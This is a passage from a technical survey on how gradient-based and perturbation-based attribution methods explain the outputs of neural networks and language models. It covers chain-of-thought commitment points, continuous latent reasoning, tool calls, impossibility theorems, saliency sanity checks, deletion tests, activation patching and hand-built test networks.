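- *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the idea of chained scores to models that also take images.

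The exception is Integrated Policy Gradient, in which Li and colleagues weight each token by the outcome of its run. They use both correctness and the length of the reasoning as outcomes. A gradient on a fixed text could not explain length, because the text's length does not vary.

### When is the answer settled?

If a model's answer is already fixed halfway through its reasoning, attributing the answer to the second half makes little sense. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where the answer becomes fixed by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and forcing an answer. They tested three open models on four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science. Confidence usually rose in one large step. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The step came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning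 for Gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. After the step, the models often rechecked the answer, but it no longer changed.

To test the boundary, Scalena and colleagues altered random numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on a set of olympiad-style problems. When they altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 61% when they altered a fifth of the numbers before it and ended the text there. With half of the numbers altered, 72% stayed the same in the first case and 27% in the second. They conclude that the later steps have little to no influence, which is slightly too strong, since altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. They also kept only texts in which reasoning had made a clear difference, so the results don't cover easy questions.

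Bogdan and colleagues' objection applies to this method because it forces an answer. A model may be almost certain to reach a particular answer long before it could state it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found many such cases by letting the model continue 50 times from each step. They used 180 mathematics problems and small Qwen3 models, and measured a step's importance by its advantage, the change in the probability of reaching a given final answer. When the smallest model reasoned at length, its chance of ending up correct was above 50% from the first step onwards in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% when it reasoned briefly. The calculation that produced the answer may have been necessary in those responses, but the model was already likely to perform it.

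Du and colleagues then tested whether a reader can tell from the text which steps matter. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing, but the second, about the coordinates of one point, raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Language models asked to pick out such steps did better than a simple baseline but stayed far below the limit set by noise in the measurements. A model trained on thousands of measured examples came close to that limit for responses that ended in a wrong answer but not for correct ones, so reading a chain of thought is no replacement for measuring the effects of its steps.

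### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

A model can also reason without sampling tokens. In Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", the model feeds the vector it has computed at the last position straight back as the next input, instead of picking a word and looking up its embedding. Every reasoning step is then differentiable, so the gradient of the answer's score reaches the prompt through the reasoning as well as directly, and includes the part that fixed-text gradients leave out. The model actually computes this smooth function, so it isn't a relaxation added for the sake of explanation.

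*GradCuit* (2026) uses this property to improve such internal states while a model works on a problem, then examines the gradients. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on three sets of problems, the states most strongly influenced connecting words such as "because" and "therefore". The paper infers that the states mainly govern how the model moves from one step to the next. A simpler explanation may be that the gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks as the token becomes certain. With respect to the token's own score, the gradient is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. Connecting words often come where several continuations are possible, so they would tend to have large gradients whatever the states do. The model also still samples the words after the states one by one, so the gradient again describes a given text.

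Nobody can read reasoning done in continuous states. An attribution may show that the third internal state had a large effect on the answer, but the state is a list of thousands of numbers with no agreed meaning. The methods of Bogdan and Macar and their colleagues don't work here either, because they compare a sentence with randomly sampled alternatives that mean something different, and a continuous state follows from the prompt with no randomness. Researchers can still alter the states. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) shifts them in chosen directions or swaps them between questions, on the reasoning that altering a state should change the answer if the state encodes a real reasoning step. Such a test can show that a state matters, but not what the step is, which a sentence such as "convert the miles first" would make clear.

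### Calls to outside tools

A tool call adds a discrete step outside the model. Suppose a user asks for the price of three tickets at \$40 each with a 20% discount. The model writes the call `3*40*0.8`, a calculator returns 96, the result is added to the model's input as text, and the model answers "\$96".

Gradients can explain both sides of the call. The probability of "0.8" in the call has a gradient with respect to the words "20%" in the prompt, and the probability of "96" in the answer has one with respect to the calculator's output. FlashTrace can also take a whole sequence of tool use as its target. But with the text fixed, the gradient attributes the answer almost entirely to the returned 96, which the model only had to copy, and hardly at all to the discount. A 25% discount would have changed the call to `3*40*0.75` and the answer to \$90. The gradient misses this effect because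 the calculator takes in one string of characters and returns another, with no derivative connecting them.

The log of the call partly makes up for the missing gradient, as the trace does in NS-VQA, because it shows an error in the call, though not necessarily its cause. For a calculator or a short program, one can also edit the call, run it again and let the model finish its answer. This gives a reliable perturbation estimate because the same input always produces the same output.

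A search engine is harder to rerun. It picks a few pages from a long ranking, so a small change to the query may change none of the results or all of them, and the same query can return different pages a week later. Saving the results makes the original run repeatable, but estimating the effect through the text also requires results for queries the model could have sent but didn't. If an agent makes 20 searches per task, explaining one answer with a policy-gradient estimate from 1,000 runs takes 20,000 searches.

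Some calls can't be repeated, such as those that send an email, delete a file or make a payment. The user can run the agent on a simulated mailbox or a copy of the files instead. The scores then apply to the real system only to the extent that the simulation or copy returns what the real system would have.

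## How can an explanation be tested, whether its gradient is exact or estimated?

A model without any discrete steps can still get a misleading explanation. Take two functions of one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1:

$$F(x) = x, \qquad G(x) = 3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

$F$ rises steadily to 1, while $G$ rises to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to 1. Both outputs end 1 above the baseline, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But raising $x$ from 1 to 1.2 raises $F$ to 1.2 and lowers $G$ to 0.8, so a positive score does not show that raising $x$ further will raise the output.

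### What complete scores can't tell

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such pairs exist for every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both qualify. The theorem makes two assumptions:

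- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include functions that behave in either of two chosen ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose a user has a rule that infers from the score whether the model's output rises or falls near the input. If the rule correctly identifies every falling model with probability at least 0.9, there are rising models that it correctly identifies with probability no more than about 0.1, so it does no better on those models than random guessing that answers "falling" 90% of the time.

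This is a worst case, and a user who knows that the model is nearly linear can ignore it. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether each method could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

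The plain gradient is reliable only for determining whether a small enough change to an input would alter the output. For broader questions, Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question first and then running the model on altered inputs. For ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms. That guarantee assumes a limit on how fast the output can change. A program has no such limit, so thousands of random runs can miss a branch that applies only between 3.141 and 3.142. A table entry with eight possible colours is easier to test, because one can try all eight.

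When two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of the inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. Retraining the network can change which input it relies on, so a complete ranking must either change too or contradict some of the models.

### Randomising the weights

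The best-known test checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels. An explanation of what the network has learned should change in both cases.

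Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers, the bird in the picture was still visible in the maps, because both methods multiply by the input. But the signs of the scores had changed. The rank correlation between the old and new maps (1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders) fell to about zero almost at once for signed scores, but stayed well above zero for absolute values.

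Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so similar maps don't count against the method. They put two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one, so it passed the test, as the plain gradient did.

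*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that a map of pure noise does extremely well on these checks, because two noise maps are never alike. It also shows that randomising the upper layers leaves a lot unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no upper layer can make the patch matter, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation.

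*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the check, which can expose a method that ignores the model but can't rank the methods that pass. It is also a poor test of sampled estimates, because a policy-gradient estimate from too few runs varies each time it is computed, even if the model hasn't changed. One should therefore first run the estimator twice on the same model, and count a change after randomisation only if it is larger than the difference between those two runs.

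### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

A deletion test removes the inputs with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. ROAD and the tests of FlashTrace and DeltaTrace work this way. They compare the scores with the model's behaviour, whereas the Taylor-CAM user study measured what people could recover from the pictures.

Deletion and randomisation tests can rank methods very differently. When Binder and colleagues replaced patches of a picture with blurred copies, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although it does worst of the four under randomisation. They attribute the difference to noise, which improves a map's score under randomisation but lowers it under deletion.

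Deletion has the same weakness as the grey square, because the altered picture may be unlike the pictures the network was trained on. Retraining the network on altered pictures removes this problem, but the test is then of a different network. Deletion also favours similar methods such as occlusion, which computes its scores by deleting parts of the picture.

A discrete answer makes the test coarser, because the output changes only when the answer flips. For the function that compares $3a + b$ with a threshold, the rankings "$a$ first" and "$b$ first" get the same result at (1, 1) if the threshold is 3.5 or 0.5, but different results if it is 2.

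### Comparing the gradient with an intervention

For values inside a network, activation patching provides a direct comparison. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and, separately, "The Colosseum is in". One reruns the first prompt but replaces a component's value $h$ with the value $h'$ it had on the second prompt, and measures how much the score for "Paris" falls. This takes one run per component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass:

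$$F(h') - F(h) \approx (h' - h)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}$$

This estimate is gradient times input with another run as the baseline, and it fails in the same cases. It is 0 for a component whose effect has saturated, and for one that affects the output only through a threshold.

One can test an explanation by actually patching its top-ranked components. This catches components that scored too high but misses those that wrongly scored zero, so one should also patch a random sample from the bottom of the list. Real patching works across discrete steps because it needs only the model's output, although a model that samples its text needs many runs per patch. Like occlusion, it misses components that are each enough on their own.

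Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, asked whether the gradient flow through a component reflects its importance. Where backpropagation adds up the paths, they took the maximum, which finds the single path with the largest product of slopes. (Multiplying by a negative slope turns the larger of two numbers into the smaller, so the variant with absolute values is safer.)

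They trained a one-layer transformer to decide whether the first number in a list of ten occurs again. Attention in a transformer compares a "query" from one position with "keys" from the others, so they expected most of the flow to pass through the query of the first number and the keys of the rest, above all the repeated one, and it did. They then examined a six-layer version of BERT, a language model, as it chose between verb forms such as "have" and "has" in 670 sentences. In the last layer, 76% of the flow from the sentence's subject passed through the keys.

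Du and colleagues say that this validates gradient flow as a sign of importance, but they judged in advance which components were important, based on the transformer's design, and didn't intervene on them. The result shows that the flow matches a reasonable expectation in a small model. Patching the keys would have been a stronger test. They also expected the flow to spread over more paths in harder tasks, but the data clearly contradicted this.

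A discrete step can make flow unrelated to importance. In the earlier example where one input also bypasses the threshold, all the flow goes through the bypass, although the threshold produced nearly all of the rise in the output.

### Networks with a planted answer

An explanation may look wrong because the method failed or because the model learned a shortcut. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) remove this doubt by setting a network's weights by hand so that it works as a logical circuit. They built 14 graph neural networks, each of which detects one group of atoms, called a motif. These networks treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and neighbouring atoms exchange messages in each layer. One unit might respond to "nitrogen bonded to at least four carbons", and later layers combine such facts until a single atom has the evidence for the whole motif. They tested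 each network on more than five million molecules without its motif, plus those that contained it, and found no errors.

The correct explanation is therefore the set of atoms in the motif, including neighbours whose presence the motif requires. Matuszek and colleagues measured how often a method scored a motif atom above another atom in the same molecule (AUROC, where chance gives 0.5). They also compared two ways of computing the output. If $s_i$ is the evidence at atom $i$, one version returns the largest $s_i$, and the other returns

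$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \prod_i \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s_i)\Big)$$

which was exactly 0 or 1 for every molecule they tested.

| Method | AUROC, largest $s_i$ | AUROC, output of 0 or 1 | Motifs without ranking errors, output of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 11 of 14 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.987 | 0.989 | 2 of 14 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0 |
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0 |
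| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 1 of 14 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0 |

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX look for a part of the molecule that accounts for the prediction. PGExplainer relies on the atoms' values in the last layer, which are mostly zero in these networks. For GNNExplainer, the researchers tried 50,000 settings on one molecule with a simple motif, and none worked.

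Saliency and gradient times input fail with the second output because it is flat at every real molecule, as in the ReLU example of saturation. They do well with the first output, but when a molecule has several copies of the motif, the maximum passes the gradient to only one of them. Sampled Shapley values made more errors on larger motifs, and taking more samples reduced the errors.

Integrated gradients failed mainly on one motif, where it ranked the atoms correctly in only 964 of 1,137 molecules. In the case that Matuszek and colleagues trace, a nitrogen has four carbon neighbours, three in the motif and one outside it. The outside carbon scored higher than two atoms of the motif. The path from the baseline scales every atom and bond by $\alpha$, and a message multiplies three such values, so the nitrogen receives $4\alpha^3$. The unit for "at least four carbons" subtracts 3:

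$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

At $\alpha = 0.97$, the unit is at 0.65. Strengthening the outside carbon by a small amount $\varepsilon$ strengthens its message by $\varepsilon\alpha^2$, which raises the unit by the same amount. The increase passes to another unit on the nitrogen, then to a nearby atom, the atom that collects the evidence, and the output. The gradient for the outside carbon appears at about $\alpha = 0.96$ and peaks near 0.98, and integrated gradients adds this gradient to the score.

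The network detects the motif with or without such a carbon, because a separate circuit handles nitrogens with three carbon neighbours. Integrated gradients has added up the slopes correctly, but it measured them on impossible molecules that contain 97% of a carbon atom.

Matuszek and colleagues then made the failure common. For a three-atom motif, they added layers that only pass facts along, provided each atom has a neighbour. The predictions on real molecules stayed the same, but the share of molecules that integrated gradients ranked perfectly fell from 100% to 7.6%. The two networks agree on real molecules but differ on the scaled ones between the baseline and each molecule, much as the three versions of AND agree only at 0 and 1. The result is therefore consistent with the guarantee that integrated gradients depends only on the function a network computes.

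These networks show that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens in trained networks, and Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank methods. The motifs contain no rings, and the test checks only the order of the scores. The results also depend on the architecture. On a hand-built network with a more conventional design, which detects fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond, integrated gradients scored only 0.708 and saliency 0.788. One reason is that this network represents oxygen as all zeros, the same as the baseline, so integrated gradients gives the oxygen no credit.

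### Tests that survive a discrete step

Deletion and real patching need only the model's outputs, so they work on NS-VQA or a model that calls a calculator. Randomisation needs a small change so that it alters the program as well as the network's weights. For instance, one can replace `filter_color[red]` with `filter_color[green]` and check that the explanation changes accordingly. The plain gradient fails this test because its map is zero before and after the replacement.

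A known program can also provide a correct answer to test an explanation against. For the question about red cubes, changing object 3's colour alone has no effect. But Shapley values might still give that colour some credit, because it would matter if the baseline also moved object 3 to the other side of the sphere. Running the program can show exactly whether the colour matters alone or in combination with other changes, so the tester has to choose which of these an explanation should measure before calling a score wrong. Correct scores are harder to establish for pixels. CLEVR's generator records where each object is, but if the parser recognises cubes by their colour, the pixels at the recorded location would matter for the wrong reason. Setting the weights by hand, as in WOMBAT, avoids this problem.

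An estimated gradient can be compared with the exact one when a model has few enough symbols to list every combination. The comparison should cover both direction and ranking. Suppose the exact gradient is (1, 0.10, 0.05, 0) and the estimate is (1, 0, 0.05, 0.10). Their cosine similarity is 0.99, but the estimate ranks an input with no effect second, and the rank correlation is only 0.2. The error would barely affect optimisation, but it would mislead a reader of the explanation about the second most important input.

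Maene and colleagues, De Smet and colleagues, and Minervini and colleagues all compared estimated gradients with exact ones, but for training. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* uses estimated gradients for attribution, but only for models that return a confidence score. One could make the same comparison for attribution by explaining single answers from a trained network with a small program, then reporting how the inputs rank and how much that ranking varies over repeated estimates.

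Even perfect agreement would only show that the estimate is accurate. The exact derivative of the expected outcome can still have the opposite sign from a bit's effect on the actual answer, as it did in the program with bits $a$, $b$ and $c$. To find that error, one has to flip the bit in the model that people use.
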